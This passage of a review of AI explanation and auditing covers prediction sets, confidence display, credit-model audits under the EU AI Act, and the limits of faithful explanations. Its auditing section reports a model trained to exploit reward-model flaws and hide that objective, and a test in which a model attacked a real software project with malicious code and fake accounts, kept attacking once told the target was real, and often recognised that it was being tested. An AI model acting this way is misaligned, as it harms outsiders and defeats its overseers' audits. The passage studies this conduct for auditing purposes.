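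### Experiments with lists

The evidence on lists comes mainly from lay people. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people to identify objects in photographs, emotions in online comments or types of name in sentences. In the main experiment, some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and others saw a conformal list. The two kinds of list contained the correct answer about equally often, but the conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

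People were more accurate with conformal lists than with three fixed answers on all three tasks, scoring 59.1% against 55.4% for emotions. They were not consistently faster, and on two of the tasks the model's top answer was more accurate than people with any kind of help. Where the model was bad at recognising an object, such as a bandage or a bucket, the lists tended to make people less accurate than they were on their own. The experiment did not compare the lists with the display they would usually replace, a single answer with a confidence figure.

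In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people should be free to ignore the list. Their 2,751 participants sorted images into 16 categories. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time. Participants who had to choose from the list did better than those who could also choose other categories, apparently because people did not know when to depart from it.

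That result is a poor argument for restricting a doctor, because the participants were less accurate than the classifier and had only the image, whereas a doctor may have examined the patient. A later paper, *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024), develops a way to cap how often a compulsory list makes someone fail on a case they would have got right alone. It shows that a lower cap can reduce average accuracy.

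### Hiding unreliable predictions

If experts follow wrong predictions despite a warning, the software could withhold any prediction that is likely to be wrong. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes this for models that answer questions about medical images, and gives the example of a cut-off of 6 on a confidence scale from 1 to 10.

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with 259 clinicians. They looked for the causes of acute respiratory failure, the same task used in the trial of biased models and image explanations that Sarah Jabbour led. For some diagnoses, one group saw predictions that were nearly always wrong, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you".

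| Condition | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 66% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 56% |
| Wrong predictions hidden | 64% |

Hiding the predictions recovered most of the lost accuracy, but clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they did with no AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real system cannot do this, so it would probably help less.

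### Percentages, frequencies and words

A probability of 7% can also be stated as a frequency ("7 out of 100 patients like this") or a phrase ("melanoma is unlikely"). Zhang and colleagues chose frequencies because earlier research had found that people understand them better than probabilities. In their experiment, everyone who was shown the AI's confidence saw the same wording, so the results don't show how much the wording helped. Frequencies do have the advantage of referring to a group, so an expert can ask which patients "7 out of 100" refers to and learn whether the figure describes the archive or the clinic.

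Rounding can undo this. Zhang and colleagues rounded to the nearest tenth. That does little harm at high confidence, but it would turn the 7% risk of melanoma into "1 out of 10", which is the dermatologist's threshold for surgery.

Words are less precise than numbers, even between professionals. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) notes that the meaning of radiologists' hedging phrases varies with context, and uses an expert-checked ranking to convert the phrases into probabilities. *CheXthought* (2026) collected the written reasoning of people reading chest X-rays. They used words such as "may" or "likely" in 78.1% of the texts about pneumonia and 47.7% of those about a collapsed lung. In 23.0% of cases, the readers sounded confident but disagreed with the original report, and in 22.7% they sounded unsure but agreed with it.

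For the lesion in the clinic, a reasonable display would give the numbers separately: "About 7 of 100 lesions like this one in this clinic are melanomas (plausible range 3 to 17). Of the last 300 lesions here that the system rated between 5% and 10%, 24 were melanomas." The words "low risk" could follow the figures but should not replace them, because the dermatologist may define "low" differently.

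Some researchers would adjust calibrated probabilities before showing them to people. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) did this using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people distort probabilities when they make decisions, and people made better decisions with the adjusted figures. This might suit a lay user who makes one simple choice, but it is risky with experts. A doctor who combines an adjusted figure with a base rate or compares it with a treatment threshold can get the wrong result.

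### Confidence stated by language models

A language model can give a confidence figure for almost any answer when asked. It produces the figure as text, like the rest of the answer, so "90% sure" may not correspond to any calculation or record. People still respond to such figures, as participants did in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

Developers can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. These depend on wording as well as content, so a model may split its probability between "heart failure" and "cardiac failure" even when it gives almost no probability to any other diagnosis.

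Sampling avoids this problem. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes a system that generates several diagnoses for the same case, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they are spread. The measure, semantic entropy, is 0 if all the answers agree. In a simplified case with ten answers, seven for heart failure and three for pneumonia, it is:

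−(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.88

The maximum value for two groups is 1. If the value exceeds a threshold, the system flags the case for further review. But consistent answers can still be wrong, since a model that makes the same mistake ten times also scores 0.

How well calibrated the stated figures are now depends on the model and the task, so a doctor cannot rely on one general value. Research from 2026 still treats overconfidence as an unsolved problem. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports a study by Succi and colleagues, published that April, in which language models were often much better at naming a final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possible diagnoses while the evidence was incomplete. A doctor who asks such a model for its confidence early in an investigation may therefore get a firm answer too soon.

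Training can help models express uncertainty. WashU's *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know* describes a 2026 method for teaching clinical models to give more trustworthy estimates of their certainty. University of Minnesota's *UMN Researchers Develop AI Framework to Identify Diagnostic Uncertainty* describes ConfiDx, a language model trained with medical guidelines to detect when the evidence does not settle the diagnosis and to explain why. Physicians who used it became better at both tasks.

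A hospital can use a model's stated confidence without waiting for better training. It can collect the cases in which the model stated 90% confidence and count how many of the answers were right. If only 70% were right, it can show doctors 70% instead of 90% for such cases. The hospital would have to count again whenever the supplier updated the model or somebody changed the model's instructions.

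## What does an auditor need beyond explanations of single outputs?

An auditor asks whether a system meets a standard across many cases. A hospital does this when it counts how often its model was right when it stated 90% confidence. The hospital could learn almost nothing about this from a single case. Sometimes the auditor must also check whether the explanations an organisation gives to other people are true.

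Both questions require several kinds of evidence. For the bank in the loan example, an auditor might want the following:

| Evidence | Example of what it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Documentation | The developer tested the system only on borrowers in one city |
| Records of data and versions | The bank raised its threshold a week before a refusal |
| Error rates by group | The bank refuses more good borrowers in one group than in another |
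| Tests with altered inputs | Changing only the applicant's address changes the score |
| Logs of individual decisions | A refusal was based on somebody else's payment record |
| Access to the model | The model responds to a feature that the documentation leaves out |

### True explanations and unequal refusals

Suppose the bank uses its original rule (40 + 0.8 × income − 12 × missed payments, with approval at 60) in a city and in the surrounding countryside. Rents are lower in the countryside, so people there can repay the same loan on a smaller income. For a trial period, the bank lends to every applicant and records what the rule would have decided.

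| | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who repaid | 900 | 900 |
| Of these, refused by the rule | 90 | 270 |
| Refusal rate among people who repaid | 10% | 30% |

A countryside applicant with an income of 23 and no missed payments scores 58.4. The bank could truthfully explain that an income of 25 would have led to approval. It is reasonable for a lender to consider income, and a city applicant with the same record would get the same explanation. An auditor could read the explanations of all 360 mistaken refusals without finding anything wrong.

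A test with altered inputs would find nothing either. If the auditor moves the applicant's address to the city, the score stays at 58.4, because the rule doesn't use addresses. This test would expose a rule that deducts points for living in a certain district, but the auditor has to compare error rates to find a criterion that the bank applies equally to everyone and that still affects two groups differently.

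The comparison needs enough cases. A 95% interval for the difference between two rates is approximately:

p₂ − p₁ ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With 900 people who repaid in each group, the interval around the difference of 20 percentage points runs from about 16 to 24. If each group had only 30 such people, and the rule refused three in one group and nine in the other, the interval would run from about 0 to 40, and the auditor could conclude very little.

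An auditor also needs repayment data on refused applicants, which banks normally lack. The auditor could ask the bank to approve a random sample of applicants below the threshold, or look for repayment records on loans that refused applicants got elsewhere. The auditor also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and a bank may not record characteristics such as ethnicity.

A gap of this size gives the auditor a reason to ask whether income after rent would predict repayment at least as well. If so, the bank could use a fairer rule without losing accuracy. The gap doesn't by itself prove unlawful discrimination.

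The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, justifies regulation partly by arguing that it may be hard to assess whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged when nobody can find out why a system made a decision. That is true for an individual, but in this case everybody knows exactly why the bank refused each applicant, and the disadvantage still only shows up when someone counts the refusals across applicants.

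### Checking explanations from the outside

An auditor who doubts the bank's explanations could collect them from many applicants and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases this would take. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule that holds within a region around one person, such as "applicants with no missed payments and an income between 20 and 24 are refused". The audit then works like this:

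1. The auditor receives a random sample of people, with the decision and the explanation that each person got.
2. For each explanation, the auditor finds the other people in the sample who fall within its region.
3. If the simple rule gives the wrong decision for too many of them, the explanation is bad.
4. The auditor estimates what share of all explanations are bad.

The second step is difficult because it requires a large sample. If each region contains one in 10,000 applicants, a sample of 1,000 people has an average of 0.1 other people per region, so about nine in ten explanations can't be checked against anyone. To get ten comparisons for each explanation, the auditor would need about 100,000 applicants.

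Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of the population in the smallest region the locality, λ. They prove that no method of auditing can do well in every case with much less than 1/λ people. They also give a method that always succeeds with a number of people on the order of:

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here γ is the error rate at which the auditor calls an explanation bad, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the auditor's tolerances. Once the regions are small, halving their size roughly doubles the number of people needed.

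When a model has many features, each explanation tends to apply only to a very small region. In one theoretical example, the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Any explanation that draws a straight boundary around a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that maximum is less than one in a billion.

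The example is artificial, and the lower bound concerns the worst case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some explanations for tabular data with few features can be audited this way. Their definition doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP attribution doesn't specify a region in which it is supposed to hold. Passing the audit would be only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead.

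Even so, a consumer organisation that asks its members to send in their refusal letters would probably never have enough of them to verify explanations of a complex model. An auditor who can submit invented applications is in a much better position, because they can create a thousand applicants within one region and see what the model decides. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think greater access is the only way forward, but they don't say exactly what kind.

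### Explanations from an interested party

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions. They separate cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may sue. In an adversarial setting, whoever supplies the explanation has a reason to choose one that nobody can challenge.

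The party supplying an explanation usually has many to choose from. On a standard credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP attributions could differ even where the predictions were the same. On a breast cancer dataset, the attributions of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

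Other researchers have shown that a provider can also manipulate explanations. An examiner who sees the source code and training data could rule out manipulation, but Bordt and colleagues argue that even this examiner couldn't identify the correct explanation, because a complex model has no single true reason for a decision. They recommend that the examiner choose an independent set of cases, run them through the model and compare the results for different groups.

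This is good advice for questions about discrimination, as the example of the city and the countryside shows. But their conclusion that explanations become useless once an examiner can query the system goes too far. People have a legal right to a true explanation, so somebody has to check what they were told. Some explanations are easy to check. If the bank tells an applicant that an income of 25 would have led to approval, an auditor can submit the same application with an income of 25. An attribution of −8 for income can't be tested this simply, because it depends on the method and the comparison group.

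This is a reason to prefer counterfactuals when the two sides have opposing interests. The bank can still choose whichever of the many true counterfactuals suits it best, but it can't safely give a false one.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act gives authorities more to work with than explanations. Three of its articles, together with an annex, set the main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring:

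- **Article 11 and Annex IV** require the provider (usually the developer) to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date.
- **Article 13** requires instructions for the organisations that use the system, including its capabilities, its limits and how to interpret its output.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system.

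The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires documentation of the system's purpose, its version and relation to earlier versions, and its interactions with other software, including other AI systems. It also requires the system's general logic, the origin of its training data, its test results and its accuracy for particular groups. Small companies can use a simplified form, and *Article 11* allows the Commission to amend the annex as technology changes.

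None of this binds providers yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the postponed rules apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards are late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, but by October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

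The larger weakness is that providers of credit scoring systems will assess their own compliance, and no outside body will check the documentation before the system is used. Authorities can ask for the documentation and the training data later, but they can demand the source code only if it is necessary and testing and documentation have proved insufficient. Whether anyone else verifies the documentation will therefore depend on how often authorities ask for it.

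### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

The EU AI Act doesn't name any explanation method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which of ten common methods suits each duty. They rated every method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it includes only features that influence the output and whether similar cases get similar explanations. For each article, they averaged a method's ratings on the properties they judged the article to require.

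| Duty | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation to an affected person (Article 86) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Instructions and oversight (Articles 13–14) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

Anchors produces short if-then rules for single outputs, RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to produce rules, and a partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how the average output changes with one feature.

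These scores are expert judgments, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues then reviewed them against the literature and changed every one. They warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

The ranking also depends on small differences. For technical documentation, SHAP's score is the average of 0.87 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for level of detail. If the experts had rated SHAP's stability 3 instead of 4, its robustness would be 0.70 and its total 0.72, which would put it behind RuleSHAP. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking stayed the same when they changed the weight of each legal requirement, but they did not vary the ratings in that test.

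SHAP's top rating for faithfulness is hard to reconcile with Bordt and colleagues' view that a complex model has no uniquely correct attribution. An auditor can use the ratings to shortlist methods, but still has to test the chosen one on the system being audited.

### Looking inside a model

Tests with altered inputs work only if the auditor thinks of the right input to alter. This is manageable with a loan application, which has a fixed list of features. A language model accepts any text, so an auditor could run thousands of tests without trying the input that would reveal a problem.

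Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied this problem in a March 2025 exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated raters used in training. They taught it, for instance, that these raters favour recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The model did not readily reveal this objective when asked.

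Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried unusual prompts and used tools for tracing what the model represents internally. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find the objective.

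This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind matters most, since the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data. The exercise was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the teams knew there was something to find.

Later work automated such audits and tested them more widely. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent working alone found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) introduced 56 test models covering 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Tools that performed well on their own did not always help an agent that had to decide when to use them, and how hard a behaviour was to find depended strongly on how the researchers had planted it. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective, unless the same audit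 has succeeded on similar models with known hidden objectives.

### Testing the explanation of an incident

Auditors sometimes have to explain something that has already gone wrong. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. The test had internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. The model attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs.

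During the attack, the model had called its targets "personas". An obvious explanation was that it had mistaken real people for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, tested this explanation by replaying the scenario:

1. They condensed the record of the run, up to the point just before the model submitted the code, into a summary from which the model could continue. Long tasks commonly use such summaries.
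2. They edited the summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the internet's responses, so the model could not harm anyone.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise and whether it would harm a real person.

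If a lack of information had caused the attack, the edits should have reduced it. After about four edits on average, the model usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

The replays are strong evidence that the model didn't simply lack the facts, but weaker evidence for the explanation Järviniemi and colleagues prefer, which they call motivated reasoning. In support of it, they identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although human programmers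 use such files too.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded finishing the task too strongly. They call their evidence relatively indirect, because they had no detailed information about the training. The Institute was also investigating an incident in its own test, so it is useful that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is reviewing the same records.

Auditors also can't assume that an advanced language model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, whereas a bank's scoring rule treats an auditor's invented applicants exactly like real ones. In a wider test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. However, the newer Claude models also recognised much more often that they might be in a test. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from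 better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

### When the evidence is somewhere else

The Institute had full transcripts and the developer's cooperation, but many organisations that must explain a decision have neither. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describes an AI-assisted decision as the result of a chain of models, data sources, software services and human choices, often controlled by different companies. The company legally required to explain the decision may control only one part of that chain.

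Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs. According to Piernot, they often fail to record the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings and thresholds.

In the loan example, suppose the bank raised its threshold from 60 to 64 sometime in March and refused an applicant with a score of 62 that month. The refusal followed the rule if the new threshold was already in force; otherwise it was an error and the bank owes the applicant a loan. An auditor can't tell which from a log that contains only the applicant's data and the word "refused". Running the application again today would show only what the current system decides.

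If a bank bought its model from a supplier, the supplier may have since replaced the version that made the decision. The bank can protect itself with a contract that requires the supplier to record every change, keep old versions available and answer questions about them. These terms have to be in the contract before anyone complains.

Logs must also be kept long enough to be used in a dispute. The AI Act will generally require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. CK, the customer who was refused a phone contract, was still in court more than five years after first winning the case. A company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence long before the courts needed it.

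An organisation that keeps all its records can still miss some when it searches them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of security tests, which found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic noticed only while collecting material for METR that the search had missed a set of records, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

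## Can a short explanation of a complex model be faithful?

A short explanation of a complex model can be faithful only if it claims to describe just part of what the model does. A letter refusing an application has room for a few sentences, while the model behind the refusal may add up the outputs of several hundred decision trees, so the letter has to leave almost everything out. It can still be accurate about one thing the applicant cares about, such as what would happen at a higher income, but the common explanation methods don't guarantee even that.

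### A simpler description must err somewhere

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A text that repeats "01" a million times is long but has low complexity, because one line of code can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The complexity of a model is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model for every input. No general method exists for calculating this length, but it is useful in proofs because it hardly depends on how somebody wrote the model down.

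Rao (2025) proved in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any description clearly simpler than a model must give a different output for at least one input. If a simpler description agreed with the model on every input, the short program for the description would also be a program for the model. The model would then be just as simple as the description, which contradicts the assumption that the description is simpler.

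The theorem does not show where the description errs or how often. Suppose the bank's software follows the rule from the loan example, but also refuses anyone whose account number is on a list of 1,000 chosen at random. The list makes the software far more complex than the rule. If the bank has ten million customers, a description that gives only the rule is wrong for at most one in 10,000 of them. The theorem applies equally to software whose decisions follow no pattern, where any short description would be wrong for a large share of customers.

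Rao concludes that a complex model cannot satisfy a law that requires "full explainability" without setting an acceptable level of error. That follows if "full" means without any error. Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contradict itself by requiring both accuracy and outputs that users can interpret. That suggestion goes too far, because a provider can write the instructions that Article 13 requires without describing the model's output for every input.

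### The length of a completely faithful explanation

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connected the length of an explanation with how well the model predicts. They call an explanation of a model's response to one input completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability that the model gives to every possible output, as precisely as anyone wants. Their main result is:

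E[−log Q(y|x)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(y|x)] + c

E stands for the average over the inputs x and correct outputs y that occur in use. The other terms are:

- **−log Q(y|x)** is the prediction loss. Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output, so the loss is 0 if the model is certain of it and grows as the probability falls.
- **L|e|** is the length of the explanation in bits, where |e| is the number of characters and L is the largest number of bits needed for one character. The logarithm after it is a small correction.
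- **C(y|x)** is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Its average measures the complexity of the task.
- **c** is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output.

The proof uses data compression. Anyone who has the input and the explanation can reconstruct the model's probabilities. A standard coding method can then identify the correct output with about −log Q(y|x) further bits, which is very few if the model gave that output a high probability. The explanation and these bits together amount to a program for producing the output, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program.

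Suppose the shortest program for a typical output has 10,000 bits and the model's loss is 2,000 bits. If we ignore the constant, a completely faithful explanation needs almost 8,000 bits, or about 1,140 characters at seven bits each. If a better model halves the loss to 1,000 bits, the minimum rises to about 1,280 characters.

Complexity that comes from chance does not make a model's explanation longer. If the task is to predict 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the results have a complexity of about 10,000 bits, but the best possible model also has a loss of 10,000 bits. Its explanation can be as short as "heads and tails are equally likely". A model that perfectly recites one particular record of 10,000 tosses has no loss, but its explanation has to contain the record in some form.

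Suzuki and Wang conclude that a complex task, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness are not all possible at once, and that developers should usually give up complete faithfulness. Their inequality is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A program can always produce an output by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of the output. For "approved" or "refused", that length is a few bits, so the inequality sets no real limit on the explanation. The inequality matters for long outputs such as texts and images, but even then it never requires an explanation much longer than the longest output.

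According to Suzuki and Wang, a developer can either explain only the behaviour that matters for the application or replace the complex model with a simpler one and accept worse performance. They advise regulators to assume that explanations will never be completely faithful. But an incomplete explanation can still be accurate. For example, "An income of 40,000 euros would have led to approval" leaves out nearly everything about the model but may be exactly right.

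### What an explanation reveals about other inputs

Even an exactly true statement about an income of 40,000 euros is of little use if the applicant ends up earning 41,000 and the model refuses them again. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, worked out when an explanation of one output supports any firm conclusion about other inputs. Their test works like this:

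1. Start with all the models the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth.
2. Keep those that give the observed output for the recipient's own case.
3. Among these, find the models for which the explanation would also be correct.
4. Draw a random sample of other cases, and compare the combinations of predictions that the models from step 3 could make with those that the models from step 2 could make.

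The explanation is informative if the sample could reveal a combination that was possible after step 2 but is impossible after step 3. An explanation that only repeats the output is perfectly faithful but fails this test.

Gradients are the simplest example. A gradient gives the slope of the score for each feature, which is how fast the score changes as that feature rises slightly. In the loan rule, the slope for income is 0.8 points per thousand euros. An applicant who knows the rule is linear can work out the whole rule from the slopes and their own score.

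Now suppose the applicant knows only that the score is a differentiable function, meaning it has a definite slope everywhere. For any such function and any finite list of other applicants, we could change the function in a tiny region around this applicant so that the slope there becomes 0.8, without changing the score of anyone on the list. Learning the slope therefore rules out no combination of scores for the others.

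Limiting the slope does not solve the problem, because the slope can still change abruptly. Suppose the applicant scores 56 with an income of 35 and wants to know the score at an income of 45 if nothing else changes.

| What the applicant knows | Possible score at an income of 45 |
|---|---|
| The slope is always less than 2 points per thousand euros, up or down | Between 36 and 76 |
| The same, and the slope at 35 is 0.8 | Between 36 and 76 |
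| The same, and the slope changes by at most 0.02 for each thousand euros | 63 to 65 |

The last row limits curvature, so the score at 45 is 56 + 0.8 × 10, give or take ½ × 0.02 × 10², which is 64 ± 1. The bank approves applications at 60, so the applicant can be sure of approval at 45. In the second row, the applicant has the same explanation but can't be sure of anything they didn't already know.

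Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is also informative if a stated limit on how fast the slope changes holds only within a certain distance of the input, as long as the gradient comes with that distance. Developers can also train models to be smoother. In research on image classifiers that they cite, ordinary models often had noisy gradients, but people could frequently interpret the gradients of models trained to withstand small changes to the image.

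### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The same pattern holds for other methods.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP attribution | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
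| Anchor without exceptions | | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

A SHAP attribution depends on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant, such as the same income. A deep enough tree can place each of the other applicants on a list in a separate tiny region that contains none of those inputs. It could then predict anything for them without changing this applicant's attribution. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight endpoints, so it soon runs out of regions, and the attribution begins to restrict what it can predict. But a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million endpoints, so knowing a limit on depth may not help much in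 practice.

The proof assumes that features vary continuously, so that two random applicants never match exactly. But missed payments are counted in whole numbers, and many applicants have none, so the result doesn't apply directly to every credit model.

An anchor is an if-then rule with a stated precision, such as "The bank refuses 95% of applicants with an income under 40 and at least one missed payment." Any or all of the applicants on a given list could be exceptions, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the bank refuses any of them. With a precision of 100%, it would guarantee that the bank refuses every applicant who meets both conditions.

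This example shows how strict the definition is. A person who belongs to the group and knows nothing else should expect a refusal, so the 95% rule is useful in the ordinary sense. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future research. They call an explanation "uninformative" if it guarantees nothing about other cases, but a developer looking for faults may not need a guarantee. Even a restriction in one tiny region makes an explanation "informative", which they describe as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a useful explanation.

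The negative result covers only counterfactuals that give some input with a different output. If the counterfactual is the nearest such input, every closer input must have the same output as the original, so the explanation gives information about a whole region. The software used in practice searches for a close input but does not guarantee that it is the nearest.

Even the nearest counterfactual doesn't tell the applicant whether the bank would approve them at higher incomes. If the nearest approval is at an income of €40,000, the applicant learns that the bank would refuse them at €36,000 or €39,000, but a complex model could refuse them again at €41,000. A limit on how quickly the score changes with income would help. Suppose the bank names an income of €45,000, states that the score there is 64, and guarantees that the score never changes by more than 2 points per thousand euros. The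 score is then at least 60 at every income from €43,000 to €47,000.

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that any anchors don't overlap. Unlike the objections of Bordt and colleagues, these results apply even when the provider is honest and everyone cooperates, because the missing information was never in the explanation.

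### How much detail people can use

When a developer has published a model's weights, the code and weights are already a complete explanation of the model. Suzuki and Wang calculate how long this explanation would take to read. They use Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies, which put the average speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. A person reading at this speed day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A model with a billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, has 16 billion bits in a common format and would take four years. Remembering it is even less realistic, since the record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

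People seem to stop using detail long before they reach these limits, as many participants did with three explanations of a credit card score or 28 images of skin lesions. Neither study varied the amount of detail to find where it stopped helping, so they don't justify a fixed maximum. The right amount probably depends on the reader's time and practice. A loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day can learn thirty lines of it, but an applicant who receives one letter probably won't.

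### Rudin's argument for readable models

A short description that matched a bank's model in every case could replace the model. If the description doesn't always match, the bank may give some applicants a false explanation of why it refused them. Rudin avoids this problem by asking for a readable model from the start. She argued that trying to explain black boxes in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm.

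*The Secrets of Machine Learning* also describes how the practice arose. Machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where an occasional error does little damage. In a high-stakes decision, even one error may be unacceptable. The paper expresses doubt that such decisions ever require a black box, and criticizes most people who use machine learning for not even trying to build a readable model.

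The usual reply is that some tasks need complex models. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that deep neural networks generally perform best where data is plentiful. It compares them with generalised additive models, which add up one curve for each feature, so a person can inspect each curve. The loan rule is a simple additive model whose curves are straight lines. Additive models lose accuracy when the output depends on combinations of many features. Some versions add a surface for each important pair of features, so they can include an extra penalty for a low income together with a missed payment. Detecting a tumour on a scan is much harder, because the tumour appears only in the combination of a great many pixels.

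Credit records and many medical records are tables with a limited number of features, and for such data the evidence mostly favours Rudin. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a new additive model on a large collection of datasets. The model ranked in the top third against 29 methods for predicting numbers and 32 for predicting categories. They also report that the additive structure helped when the test data differed from the training data. However, the rankings don't show how much less accurate the model was than the best method.

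Other results suggest that readable models are sometimes less accurate or slower to train. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) notes that additive neural networks often perform worse than transformer models and XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a readable neural network that came close to black boxes on most datasets and beat them on one, but was slightly less accurate than XGBoost on another. Some of its comparisons use figures from other papers with different test procedures, so small differences mean little. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that search for the sparsest structure take significantly longer to train, which affects the developer rather than the applicant.

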